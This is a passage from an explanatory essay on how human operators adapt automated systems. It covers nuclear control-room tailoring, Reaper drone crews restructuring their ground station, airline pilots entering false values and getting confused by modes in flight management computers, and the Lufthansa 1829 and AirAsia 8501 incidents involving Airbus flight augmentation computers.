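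- Creating new information. While filling a tank, he sets a level alarm just below the level he wants. An alarm designed to report trouble now tells him when to close the valve.
- Off-loading mental work onto the interface. He sticks a note beside a switch, so that he doesn't have to remember all night why nobody should turn it.

Some alterations are permanent. In a well-known case, operators in a nuclear control room fitted beer-tap handles to two neighbouring levers that had looked and felt alike. The handles were cheap and made it harder to grab the wrong lever by mistake.

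The operators' difficulties and strategies were strongly consistent across the two plants, even though the control rooms differed. This suggests that the strategies are responses to the work itself and not just local habits or repairs to one bad panel. The strategies also depend on knowing the plant. For example, an operator deciding which recorder door to leave open must already have an idea of which reading is likely to matter during the shift. If automation erodes operators' knowledge of the process, as Bainbridge argued, it also erodes their ability to arrange the control room usefully.

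In the same research programme, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports on a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays than the other two plants. The researchers observed eleven operators for about 88 hours in total. These operators also used task tailoring to keep their workload manageable. Besides knowing the plant, they had to know more about the interface than operators in older control rooms did.

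A hard-wired panel shows all its instruments at once, each in its own place. It shows the same things whatever is happening, so operators who want it to reflect the current situation have to add to it, with notes, marks and open doors. In the paper's terms, they must expand the degrees of freedom. Operators of computer-based designs must reduce them, because a computer can show far more combinations of data than will fit on its screens, and somebody has to decide which few to keep in view and in what form.

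This helps explain why operators sometimes tailor a system by switching off its flexibility. A screen that can show anything appeals to designers, but operators have to find the right page while something is going wrong. Doing the job well then also depends on remembering where displays are. A person who understands the reactor perfectly but cannot remember where to find the cooling pumps' display will be slow in an emergency.

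The comparison between old and new control rooms rests on three plants, which also differ in other ways. Both studies covered normal operation, so they don't show how well the arrangements work in an accident, when the operator may be wrong about which signals matter. For example, a recorder door left open to mark an earlier problem draws attention away from a new one.

### How drone crews rebuilt their job

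Anaesthetists and plant operators mostly changed how their equipment presented information. American drone crews also changed whom they could talk to and eventually what their job was.

The fullest account of how operators alter their controls and displays is Timothy Cullen's doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (2011). Cullen was an Air Force fighter pilot studying at MIT. The Reaper is a newer and more heavily armed relative of the Predator drone. Its crew works in a ground control station that may be on another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator aims the cameras. A mission intelligence coordinator keeps them in touch with the people who supply and use their information, and imagery analysts elsewhere study the video.

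Cullen interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts in 2009 and 2010, according to *Predatory networks*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, Geographical Imaginations. He also watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The public version of his thesis is heavily redacted, so readers can follow the general story but cannot check all the evidence.

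#### A crew that only gathered pictures

When the Predator first flew over Bosnia in the mid-1990s, its crew had little to decide. The pilot mainly programmed the autopilot to fly between the targets to be photographed and monitored the flight path, while two sensor operators found and tracked each target. An air operations centre in Italy sent the list of 50 to 300 targets. At first, up to 72 hours passed between a request and the picture.

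A planning team in a tent outside the control station handled all messages between the crew and the operations centre. The Predator was still experimental, and the rules barred its control station from sending or receiving classified information, so the crew talked to the planners by telephone or through the tent flaps. The video went by cable to the tent and from there to commanders and to ten or twelve analysts in the United States, who saw a worse picture than people in the region did. Cullen calls the crew at this stage "a passive source of data".

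This isolation came partly from security policy and partly from the station's design. Elish (2018), in *24/7*, reports from Cullen's thesis that the manufacturer, General Atomics, had built the control station to stand alone, so the crew could not hold a two-way conversation with other teams on the mission. The manufacturer had not given the early crews manuals either, and they had to pass on what they learned about the aircraft in person. The station also had no visible indication of how stable the aircraft was, and early Predators frequently crashed as a result.

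#### Bringing other people into the control station

The crews and their commanders changed this over several years. What they changed included the room, the communications, the tasks and even the vocabulary.

Early armed missions over Afghanistan had shown how badly the system needed better communication links. In *Innovation, technology and security*, a thesis on the history of these aircraft, Vincent (2019) describes a mission on October 7, 2001, in which a Predator followed a convoy from the Taliban leader's compound. Generals in Florida and at the Pentagon could watch the live video, but the headquarters running the wider air campaign, in Saudi Arabia, could not talk directly to the crew. Hours of confusion followed, and the Taliban leader appears to have escaped.

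In 2002 and 2003, Air Force pilots and sensor operators returned from working with the CIA and successfully argued for running missions from Nevada, where crews would have better access to secure networks and intelligence. A small team near the war zone still handled take-offs and landings, and the Nevada crews flew the rest of each mission by satellite link. When the Air Force began flying this way in 2003, one mission intelligence coordinator replaced the planning team in the tent. The coordinator worked inside the control station, in constant contact with the pilot and sensor operator.

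The designers had provided no way for crews to talk with soldiers on the ground, so crews found their own ways. One commander, whose name is redacted, regularly kept in touch with ground troops by voice and text chat and built relationships with particular commanders in Afghanistan. Other Air Force commanders also visited the troops. Eventually, crews were in direct contact with commanders, military lawyers, imagery analysts and the controllers who direct air strikes from the ground.

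The new contacts mattered because crews could not work out what was going on from the video alone. They called this "building a picture" and described it as the heart of any mission. Even on scripted training flights, they would look at something on the screen and ask, "What is that?" To answer, they had to consult ground commanders, analysts and others, and sometimes negotiate. Vincent describes an early Predator team that spotted an airstrip under construction in Afghanistan and asked colleagues on the ground for clearance to strike two people whose clothes looked foreign. The two turned out to be CIA personnel, which the team could not have learned from a sharper image.

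Crews also came to expect reasons for their orders. In The National Interest's *What?*, a Predator commander says his people "force the units to tell us why we are there". He wants crews to know what they are looking for before they reach the target, and says this makes them keener to do the work.

#### From gathering data to taking part in decisions

Arming the Predator increased the crew's influence more than any change to the control station did. In Cullen's account, pilots became decision makers once crews could fire missiles, because they could affect the battlefield, see the result and adjust. His claim is that crews could contribute to the decision to strike, which is separate from having the authority to order or refuse a strike. Crews helped assess threats and gave commanders an interpretation of events as well as images.

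The 42nd Attack Squadron, a Reaper unit, changed how it described its crews' work. It said that its sensor operators "flew a targeting pod", as a fighter crew would, rather than "operated a sensor ball", and it renamed the intelligence coordinator an "intelligence crewmember". Geographical Imaginations quotes Cullen as saying that the squadron meant these words to influence how crews saw themselves and how assertive they were on a mission.

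Cullen acknowledges that crews restructured the station and their tasks partly to gain status, moving from collecting and passing on data to higher-status work. The changes may still have been good, since a crew that understands its mission is probably better at it as well as prouder of it. But people who gain status from a change seldom report that it made their organisation worse, so there is reason to be careful about accepting the crews' own view that their new role improved the results.

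Elish makes the related point that Cullen's commitment to winning respect for drone crews may limit his analysis, but she finds his account of their skill consistent with other research on how people work with complex machines. The historian David Mindell, in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an excerpt from his 2015 book, also concludes that the Predator's users led much of its evolution and that its crews feel deeply present on the battlefield. He counts more than 150 people involved in each round-the-clock patrol of four aircraft. Because Mindell was Cullen's thesis adviser, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected researchers would be.

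Mindell's "users" also include the troops the aircraft supported and the commanders who deployed it. Crews improvised the chat links and many of the working methods, but the move to Nevada needed commanders' agreement, and people far senior to the crews decided to arm the aircraft. In the thesis, therefore, operators altered their equipment with considerable help from their superiors, which few anaesthetists or night-shift plant operators can count on.

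### Whether altering the equipment increases control

The drone crews gained information and some influence over what happened next. Plant operators who silence a meaningless alarm get a similar but smaller benefit, because they are more likely to notice the alarm that matters. Both groups gain control, since decision authority depends partly on information.

More communication doesn't always give a crew more freedom to decide, though, because the link it uses to question a commander also carries the commander's instructions. In Bosnia the crew had little discretion because nobody could easily reach them except to hand over a list of targets. A later crew could explain what it saw, but a general on the other side of the world could watch the same video and disagree. History News Network's *Herman Melville’s Take on Technology Echoes in Today’s Conversation About Drones* calls the Predator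 cockpit a node that joins people and information, and describes the crew's job as sorting through conflicting representations and agendas. A crew under pressure may not have time to do this.

A shared picture can still be wrong. Elish discusses a 2003 incident in Iraq in which two American pilots mistook a line of British vehicles for Iraqi ones carrying rocket launchers. Mair and colleagues, who analysed the incident, concluded that the practices people used to keep their actions coherent could also produce incompatible versions of what was happening. The pilots were flying manned aircraft, but drone crews depend even more on this kind of talk.

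#### Faults that skill conceals

When operators compensate for a bad design, the people who could change it have less reason to fix it. The drone control station may be an example. Mica Endsley, the Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul* that engineers had designed the Predator and Reaper stations for engineers, not pilots. The displays were hard to read and badly placed, and operators had to search for information. She expected a better station in 2017, more than twenty years after the first Predators flew over Bosnia.

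Endsley blamed the rush to get the aircraft into service and the lack of human factors engineering, which means designing equipment around what people can see, reach and remember. She did not say that the crews' ingenuity had delayed the repair. The faults were hardly secret, since by her figures these aircraft had accidents at six times the rate of manned ones, and she gave the station's design as one of several reasons. An organisation counts crashes but doesn't see all the flights on which a skilled crew found the right number on the wrong screen in time. If the Air Force had judged the station by completed missions, it would have overrated the design.

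Operators still need to compensate for problems with the station, even though this hides the faults, because crews have to fly with the station they have now. But somebody should be asking crews what they had to do to complete their missions, because a list of completed missions will not include those workarounds.

#### What the next crew inherits

An alteration also affects people who had no part in it. Suppose an alarm should sound when a bearing reaches 70 degrees, and repair work keeps setting it off. An operator raises the limit to 80 and forgets to reset it. The next operator hears no alarm and assumes the bearing is below 70, when it is at 78 and rising. The first operator gained control over his own workload, but his change misled the second about the state of the plant.

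When operators fit beer-tap handles to their controls, anyone can see the change. A dated note beside a switch is nearly as good. Changes inside software are the most dangerous because the altered display usually looks just like the original. Computerised control rooms offer more opportunities to make such changes.

A Reaper drone crashed in November 2015 after a crew tried to take control of it from a station they had not calibrated to fly a Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the drone had suffered a generator failure and been diverted to this alternate landing crew. When they tried to take control, the aircraft went into a reverse-thrust mode, stalled and lost altitude. The investigators blamed the failure to calibrate the station, which nobody had modified as a workaround. But the danger is the same as with the bearing alarm, where a person uses a control in good faith and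 it does not do what its appearance suggests.

Unwritten methods have a similar weakness. The early Predator crews taught each other because they had no manuals, and Elish calls the result inefficient. A newcomer may learn a trick from a colleague without learning the reason for it, and then cannot tell when the reason no longer applies. The organisational researcher Scott Snook uses the term "practical drift" to describe how practice slowly departs from written procedure as locally efficient habits gain legitimacy through repetition. He developed the idea to explain how two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Each habit can make sense to the unit that has it but cause problems when another unit relies on the written procedure being followed.

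The obvious remedy is to record every change, but an operator who needs a form and a signature to widen an alarm limit for two hours will either put up with the noise or change the limit without telling anyone. A sensible rule would require less paperwork for changes that are visible and easy to undo, such as leaving a recorder door open, and more for those that are hidden and lasting. Software could help by marking any altered limit on the screen and restoring the original at the end of the shift unless somebody chooses to keep the change.

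Some alterations deserve to become part of the official design. Drone crews once talked to their planners through a tent flap. The Air Force later made this kind of contact official by putting an intelligence coordinator inside the drone control station. After that, a new pilot could get a question answered without knowing about the tent flap or having a resourceful commander.

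## How pilots adjust inputs and modes to steer the automation

Airline pilots cannot reorganise a certified flight deck the way drone crews reorganised their control station, but they can choose what to type into the flight management computer and which mode to select. Some use these choices to get a flightpath they cannot request directly, for example by entering a number they know to be false.

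### Why a pilot enters a false value

The computer plans a descent backwards from the point where it should end. Stell's *Analysis of Flight Management System Predictions of Idle-Thrust Descents* describes this calculation in Boeing 737 and 777 simulators. The computer starts from planned speeds, assumes the engines will idle all the way down, and works out the resulting path. Pilots can enter the end point, the speeds and the forecast wind. The computer then calculates where the descent begins. On many aircraft pilots cannot type in an earlier point, so to start down earlier they have to change something it depends on.

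As a simplified, hypothetical example, suppose an aircraft takes 20 minutes to descend at idle and averages 360 knots through the air. In still air it covers 120 nautical miles on the way down, so the computer starts the descent 120 miles from the end point. If the pilot enters a 30-knot tailwind, the computer calculates a ground speed of 390 knots and starts the descent 130 miles out. The extra ten miles are useful if the pilot expects a controller to ask her to slow down on the way.

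But the air is still calm, and the same false wind may go into other calculations. The computer predicts 20 minutes for a descent that will take nearly 22. The path is also shallower than an idle descent, so the engines must supply some thrust and burn fuel that the prediction leaves out. None of this matters much on an ordinary day, but if the pilot reads the predicted time to a controller, she passes on an error that her own entry caused.

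Pilots can also have trouble entering a true value. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the automation had surprised them. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied, and their answers included 54 reports of rejected entries. Three versions of the software were in use, with different formats for the same height restriction. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the correct format, and they were often short of time.

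### How one outdated altitude changed a descent

A case from the same survey shows how far the effects of one wrong value can spread, although the crew had not entered it to manipulate the automation. They had entered their planned cruise altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. When air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000, they did so but did not change the entry.

Later the aircraft reached the top of descent shown on the display with the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV (vertical navigation) on. In VNAV mode, the aircraft follows the computer's planned vertical path. But the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190, presumably because thrust had been reduced for a descent that did not begin. The pilots eventually traced the problem to the outdated cruise altitude.

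By then the planned path was well below them. At jet speeds a typical path drops roughly 2,000 feet per minute, so a short delay leaves an aircraft thousands of feet too high. When the pilots started down, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. The airspeed rose to the aircraft's limit, and the manoeuvre triggered an air traffic control alert.

Other pilots told Sarter and Woods about the opposite problem, in which a value did not carry over to another page. They had entered a lower speed on the cruise page, but the descent page kept the old speed, so the aircraft accelerated when they expected it to slow down. To predict the effect of a false entry, a pilot has to know which functions use it, and the page where she types it may not show them.

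Honeywell's *Understanding NG FMS Cruise Constraints* (2022), a guide to a newer system, describes a design that would correct some outdated cruise altitudes. If the crew dials in a lower altitude and selects a vertical mode more than 100 miles before the top of descent, the system treats this as a change of cruising level. It automatically updates the cruise altitude and recalculates times and fuel. This is convenient, but it makes the effect of the crew's action depend on the distance to a calculated point. A false wind entry that moved the top of descent could therefore also change what the altitude knob does.

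### What airline pilots told Australian investigators

The best figures on false entries are old and come from the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). The Bureau, then Australia's accident investigator, distributed 5,023 forms through Asia-Pacific airlines and got 1,268 back, about a quarter. The respondents included 699 captains and 457 first officers. Boeing pilots outnumbered Airbus pilots by more than five to one, and about half of the respondents were Australian. They answered anonymously, rating their agreement with 42 statements on a five-point scale and then describing specific events in their own words.

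| What pilots reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They had selected the wrong mode by mistake | 73% |
| They sometimes had to "trick" the computer with false data | 42% |
| Modes can change without adequate indication | 31% |
| Incorrect entries are hard to detect | 27% |
| They worried that the automation might be doing something they didn't know about | 21% |
| There were some modes they still did not understand | 15% |
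| They did not always know which mode was active | 11% |

The form gave the example of a pilot who enters 240 knots to make the aircraft hold 250. When pilots described their own tricks, 69% said the aim was an accurate descent profile. The most common method, at 43%, was to move the end of the descent or change a distance or height restriction. Another 24% entered a different speed, and 9% a different wind. First officers reported tricks more often than captains (48% against 39%), while Airbus and Boeing pilots reported them at nearly the same rate.

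Some of the pressure on pilots came from air traffic control. About half of the pilots agreed that the automation handled late changes from controllers badly, and many pointed out that a modern jet cannot always slow down and descend at the same time. Some controllers in Sydney also worked around the automation. An aircraft took longer to leave a holding pattern if its crew had to reprogram the computer first, so these controllers gave the crew a heading to fly immediately and named the next point on the route only after the aircraft had turned.

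The survey also gives examples of bad entries that the software accepted. The Bureau's researchers entered an end-of-descent point below the height of the airfield. Airline procedures protected against this error by prohibiting approaches in VNAV below a certain height. In another case, a crew entered the wrong outside air temperature and missed the error in the check. The autothrottle then set too little power for take-off, and the pilots had to correct it by hand during the take-off run.

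#### How far to trust the figures

The 42% is a share of the pilots who replied and doesn't measure how many flights involve a false entry. Pilots who were annoyed with their computers may have been more willing to reply. The question also gave pilots a flattering excuse by asking whether they were "forced" to trick the system.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* raises a deeper doubt about such surveys, suggesting that pilots may answer partly from beliefs that circulate in their profession, whatever their own experience. The researchers interviewed pilots who had not yet flown the Airbus A320 and used their expectations to predict how 562 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline had answered a questionnaire. For nine statements out of ten, the researchers correctly predicted whether opinion would cluster or split. They had already seen the answers, which makes the result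 less impressive, but the doubt is reasonable for a statement such as "it worries me that the automated systems may be doing something". The doubt applies less to pilots' accounts of their tricks, because they could say what they had typed and why.

#### The recommendation to remove the need for tricks

The Bureau called working around a known problem "a poor solution" and wrote of an "undesirable subculture" among aircrew. It also blamed the airlines, whose manuals did not mention the many tricks that had become a kind of standard procedure.

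It asked aircraft designers to consider better quality control of the software, "with the aim of eliminating the need for system work-arounds". It also asked for software that could accommodate changes from air traffic control and for an alert when a pilot enters incorrect data. These changes belong together, because adding the alert alone would make pilots' work-arounds harder to use without fixing the problem they solved.

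*The Advanced Technology Aircraft Survey*, the official record of the recommendations, notes that no response was expected because the Bureau had not addressed this recommendation to a specific organisation. The Bureau said later software had already corrected many of the deficiencies, so the 42% figure should not be applied to today's aircraft.

Some newer systems let a pilot request an immediate descent directly. In 2018, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described a function called VNAV-Direct, which puts the top of descent just ahead of the aircraft's present position. A pilot who receives an altitude restriction too late for a normal descent can use this function to start down at once and still aim for the right altitude at the right place. She doesn't have to enter a false tailwind, which would also distort the computer's other predictions.

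### What fifteen pilots learned on the Airbus A320

Edwin Hutchins and Barbara Holder, researchers at the University of California San Diego, followed 15 pilots as they learned to fly the A320, an automated airliner, after flying the DC-8, Fokker F-100 or Boeing 737. *Measuring Change in Pilots’ Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* (Hutchins, 2012) describes the study, which was first reported in 2001. The researchers interviewed all 15 pilots in the first days of training, 14 in their first months of airline flying, 13 after about a year and 7 after about 18 months. In the later interviews, pilots talked through their most recent flight at the controls. A researcher also rode in the cockpit for about half of the interviews.

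The pilots relied on a small set of simple models of how the automation controls the aircraft, some of them physical, such as "pulling the thrust back". According to the abstract of Hutchins and Holder's *What Pilots Learn About Autoflight While Flying On The Line*, training did not include these models, so the pilots had apparently developed them themselves.

In an A320's selected modes, the pilot sets a target, such as a heading or a speed, on a panel. In its managed modes, the computer sets the targets according to the flight plan. Pilots mastered the selected modes first. The researchers counted how often 22 terms came up in the interviews, and after a year the selected modes were more prominent than the managed ones. They were still more prominent at 18 months, although pilots had begun to talk more about the managed modes.

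*Cognitive Engineering View of VNAV* (2000) reports a survey of 203 pilots at a large US airline, in which 73% used VNAV in the climb and only 20% in the descent.

The seven pilots who gave a last interview had still not fully grasped the managed descent mode, called DES. In a simple selected descent, the thrust goes to idle, the nose moves up or down to hold the speed, and the aircraft loses height at whatever rate results, so "pulling the thrust back" is a good enough model. In DES, the aircraft follows a path that the computer has calculated, which should produce the planned speeds at idle. If the real tailwind is stronger than the pilot entered, the aircraft has to descend more steeply through the air to stay on the path, and it speeds up. A pilot who is thinking of a selected descent will wonder why the aircraft isn't holding its speed.

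Pilots also differ in their mental models of the automation. In a related study, the research group at UC San Diego asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots to judge how similar various vertical modes were, and found three groups of pilots. Some sorted the modes by what they control, such as speed or path, and others by when a pilot would use them.

The pilots learned a working method from airline flying sooner than they learned how the hardest mode worked. The finding at 18 months is based on seven pilots, and the eight who did not take part by then may have understood more or less than those seven. The researchers found it convincing enough to work with the airline and Airbus on redesigning the computer-based lesson on DES, according to UC San Diego's summary of the project.

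### When the same action has a different effect

A mode error like the one on Asiana flight 214 results from mode confusion, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) attributes to a mismatch between the operator's mental model of a machine and the machine's actual state. A pilot can be confused in this way for a long time before doing anything wrong.

Sarter and Woods collected 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In the most common case, the pilot had set the autopilot to climb or descend at a chosen rate. If that rate takes the speed outside its permitted range, the automation switches to level change, a mode that controls speed and lets the rate vary. This protects the aircraft, but a pilot who was using the rate to meet a height restriction may not notice the switch until the aircraft is too high or too low.

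Pilots ordinarily leave one mode by selecting another, but in another case this method failed. During a final descent, when the aircraft was already following the radio beams to the runway, a controller suddenly told the crew to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. They selected altitude hold and then heading select, but neither engaged, because approach mode had captured the beams and stayed engaged. They finally turned off all the automatic flight systems. They were close to the ground, in airspace that is sometimes crowded, and had little time to respond.

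Sometimes a control's effect changes with no sign on the control itself. Sherry, Feary and colleagues, in *Autopilot Tutor*, describe a wheel that sets the vertical speed. Turning it normally makes the autopilot climb or descend to the selected altitude at a new rate. If the autopilot has already begun to level off at that altitude, the same turn cancels the levelling off, and the aircraft flies away from it. A pilot who has used the wheel many times to make a climb gentler could therefore fly through his assigned altitude by turning it a few seconds later than usual. Sherry and colleagues designed a web-based trainer that labels the wheel with its current effect and gradually removes the labels, but they had not yet tested it on pilots.

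The mode display gives incomplete protection. About 80% of the Australian respondents said they looked at it when they wanted to know what the aircraft was doing, but a pilot who has no reason to wonder may not look. Boeing draws a green box around a mode name for a few seconds after it changes, yet company research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) indicated that pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. The Bureau had proposed adding a sound, which would make changes harder to miss, although crews could tire of hearing it for every harmless one.

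#### Whether experience solves the problem

Forty-five percent of Sarter and Woods's respondents agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand, three times the Australian share. Experience may explain part of the gap. Sarter and Woods's pilots averaged 944 hours on their aircraft, while the Australian survey's captains averaged 2,776 and its first officers 1,829. Within Sarter and Woods's sample, 54% of pilots new to cockpits with computer displays agreed, compared with 11% of those who had flown one before. The second group had only 19 pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

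Newer evidence suggests that the problem did not end with the aircraft of the 1990s, but it does not show how common the problem is. Air Facts' *On automation and airmanship* (2020) quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide, which says that many pilots poorly understand aspects of the automatic modes, partly because training stresses correct "button pushing" over accurate mental models. Lutat (2024), in *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down*, points to reports in NASA's incident database from pilots who were still trying to understand the automation in flight. Pilots submit those reports voluntarily, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. Lutat also mentions a light aircraft that crashed near Truckee, California, in March 2024 after the autopilot was engaged and disengaged several times. The pilot may have been confused by the automation or struggling for some other reason. All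 three sources concern how well pilots understand modes, and none updates the Australian figure on false entries.

### Knowing the trick and knowing its side effects

A pilot who understands a trick and one who has only memorised it get the same result on most flights. A pilot who understands the false tailwind she enters remembers that it makes the predicted arrival time too early, and she restores the true wind when she no longer needs the extra miles. Another pilot may know only what a colleague told him, that adding 30 knots makes the descent work. Their results differ when a controller asks for an exact arrival time, or when a software update changes which functions use the wind.

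Sarter and Woods saw something similar when they observed ten crews in training through fifteen simulator sessions. Pilots quickly learned "recipes" for standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many had gaps in their understanding that showed in unusual situations. For example, a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal take-off and climb but have difficulty applying this knowledge to an abandoned take-off. The instructors' questions exposed these gaps, which an airline would have missed if it had checked only whether the aircraft did what the pilot intended.

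Relying on recipes can also stop people from learning more. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots who can work around the parts of the automation they do not understand have less incentive to learn about them. A trick that works gives the pilot more control over today's descent but may leave her less able to handle a situation that it doesn't fit.

A false entry can also weaken the other pilot's check, which is to compare the number on the screen with the forecast or the clearance. If the captain regularly enters a wind that nobody forecast, the first officer must either query it every time or get used to seeing numbers that do not match. A typing error then becomes hard to tell from a deliberate entry. In the Australian survey, 25% of pilots said they did not always know what their colleague was doing with the automation. The obvious precaution is for the pilot to say aloud what she is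 entering, why, and when she will remove it. An airline could put this in its manual, but it would have to acknowledge that pilots make false entries.

Even a careful pilot cannot allow for a side effect that the manufacturer hasn't disclosed. In 2009 the crew of a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam knew that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, was malfunctioning. Dekker (2023), in a human factors report for the Dutch investigators, says they may have set up the cockpit to keep the fault from affecting the automation. They were using the second autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and 737 pilots' training and documentation suggested that this would be enough.

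But the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was on, and neither the manuals nor the training mentioned this. The false height made the autothrottle reduce thrust as if for landing, while the autopilot kept following the glideslope. The aircraft lost speed, stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people. If Dekker is right about the crew's intention, their choice was sensible given everything Boeing had told them. They still had to watch the airspeed, as on any approach, but they had reason to think they had already dealt with the faulty altimeter.

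## Preparing for failures and switching automation off

If Dekker is right about the Amsterdam crew, they tried to make a faulty altimeter harmless by using the autopilot that had a separate altimeter. Operators often prepare for trouble by comparing instruments that ought to agree, rehearsing what they will do if a component fails, or changing to a simpler mode while they still have time. Sometimes they switch the suspect component off. This can give them back control, but it can also remove functions they did not know depended on it. In four cases between 2014 and 2019, the results ranged from a normal landing to the death of everyone on board.

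### Getting ready for a failure

A pilot who doubts the airspeed display can check it against the nose angle and engine thrust, neither of which comes from the airspeed sensors, using a handbook that lists the speed for each combination. But instruments that look independent can share a fault. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 that flew near Perpignan, France, in 2008, three days after a rinse had left water inside two of its angle-of-attack sensors, which use small vanes to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The water froze and both vanes stopped moving. When the crew later tested the aircraft's stall protection at low altitude, it did not activate, and all seven people on board died.

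Rehearsal covers only the failures people think of. On Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 in December 2014, the first officer briefed the captain on what they would do after an engine failure or in an emergency descent, and named an airport to divert to. Ten minutes later the autopilot disconnected for a reason the briefing had not covered, and neither pilot touched the controls for nine seconds.

Moving early to a simpler mode gives people time to get used to it before they are busy. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain did this when he approached crowded waters in 2017, but he lost a safeguard that the more complicated mode had provided.

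### What else a switch turns off

A component's name can be a poor guide to what it does. The Airbus A320 has two flight augmentation computers, which mainly help control the rudder. They also calculate the speed limits on the pilots' displays, detect dangerous changes in the wind and warn when the aircraft is low on energy. If both stop, the autopilot disconnects and the sidestick works differently, even though other computers move the elevators and ailerons.

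The sidestick works differently because of what Airbus calls control laws, the rules computers use to turn a pilot's input into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law provides all the envelope protections, alternate law only some, and direct law none. When the computers lose equipment or data they need for normal law, they switch to a simpler law. A pilot who switches off a unit with no obvious connection to stalling may therefore remove the stall protection.

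How the pilot switches off a flight augmentation computer also matters. A button on the overhead panel disengages it but leaves some of its protective functions running. Pulling its circuit breakers cuts the power and stops all of its functions.

### Lufthansa 1829: frozen vanes and a protection that would not let go

On November 5, 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze as it climbed away from Bilbao with 109 people on board. BFU (2015), the German accident investigators' interim report, reconstructs what followed.

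The frozen vanes stayed at about 4.5°, a harmless angle when they froze. But the stall protection acts above a threshold that falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to that of sound) rises. By the time the aircraft was near 31,000 feet, the threshold had dropped to 4.2°, so the frozen reading wrongly indicated that the aircraft was too close to a stall.

The commander noticed that the band on the speed display marking the protected range was growing unusually fast. The co-pilot made the climb gentler to let the aircraft speed up, then disengaged the autopilot and briefly pushed the nose down. Both actions are appropriate when an aircraft is getting too slow. But the protection takes over at the threshold angle when the autopilot is off, and only 1° past it when the autopilot is on. The false reading was 0.3° past the threshold, so the co-pilot unknowingly activated the protection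 by disengaging the autopilot.

The nose kept dropping even though the co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, he said the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. He had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to stay level.

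The computers also had a cross-check that made things worse. They compare the three angles and reject any that is too far from the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that two vanes are stuck at 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°. The average is 3.5°, so the stuck vanes are each 1° away from it and the working vane is 2° away. On the actual flight, the computers rejected the only working vane about a minute after the autopilot went off.

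The crew confirmed that the airspeed was right and searched the handbook, which had no procedure for their situation. They reset the two flight augmentation computers one after the other, which did not help, and sent a message to the airline's technicians asking whether they could reset both at once. The technicians said yes, but warned that this would put the aircraft in alternate law. They then suggested switching off the third air data unit, which passes on the readings of the third vane, the good one. The crew tried this, saw no change and switched it back on.

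The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the technicians about seven minutes after the trouble began, but some forty minutes passed before the technicians suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. They proposed switching off both units, warned again about alternate law, and added five minutes later that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2. They no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

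The crew had removed only one of the two bad sources, and unit 1 was still passing on a frozen reading. Removing unit 2 worked because the computers had already rejected unit 3. The stall protection had no direct off switch, but with units 2 and 3 both out, the computers dropped to alternate law, which turned it off.

They flew on to their destination, used much of the remaining hour to get to know the aircraft in its new state, and landed safely.

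### AirAsia 8501: a reset that worked on the ground

On December 28, 2014, less than eight weeks later, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 was flying from Surabaya to Singapore at 32,000 feet with 162 people on board. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2015) traces the trouble to a cracked solder joint in the rudder travel limiter. This device reduces how far the rudder can move at high speed, so that the pilots cannot overload the tail.

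The fault was a nuisance but not dangerous, because if the limiter fails, its last setting stays in force and the autopilot and other systems keep working. Four cautions came on in just under 15 minutes. After each of the first three, the crew followed the procedure on the screen and used the buttons to turn the two flight augmentation computers off and on again, one at a time. The limiter then started working again.

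Three days earlier, on the ground in the same aircraft, the captain had watched an engineer deal with the same caution by resetting the computers' circuit breakers. He asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back, and the engineer replied that he could reset whenever the instruction appeared on the screen. The on-screen instruction was to use the buttons, not the breakers, but a pilot who had just watched somebody use the breakers could easily think the answer covered both. The caution soon returned while the aircraft was still on the ground. This time resetting the breakers did not clear it, and engineers had to replace one of the computers.

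Less than a minute after the fourth caution, the first flight augmentation computer lost power. The second lost power 17 seconds later. KNKT concludes that somebody probably reset the breakers, because the flight recorder's traces match those from when the engineer reset them on the ground. Nobody knows who did it. The conversation just before is unintelligible, and the breakers for the second computer are behind the first officer's seat, where a seated pilot can't reach them. Business Insurance (2015) reports that investigators had earlier found no evidence that the captain left his seat.

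When the second computer lost power, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the aircraft dropped to alternate law. The rudder also moved 2° to the left, and the aircraft began to roll at 6° per second. Each computer has one breaker for alternating current and one for direct current, and Airbus told the investigators that the rudder can move like this only if somebody pulls the alternating-current breaker first. Pushing the breakers back in restored the power but not the computers' functions. The pilots also had to press the overhead buttons to restore those, and nobody did.

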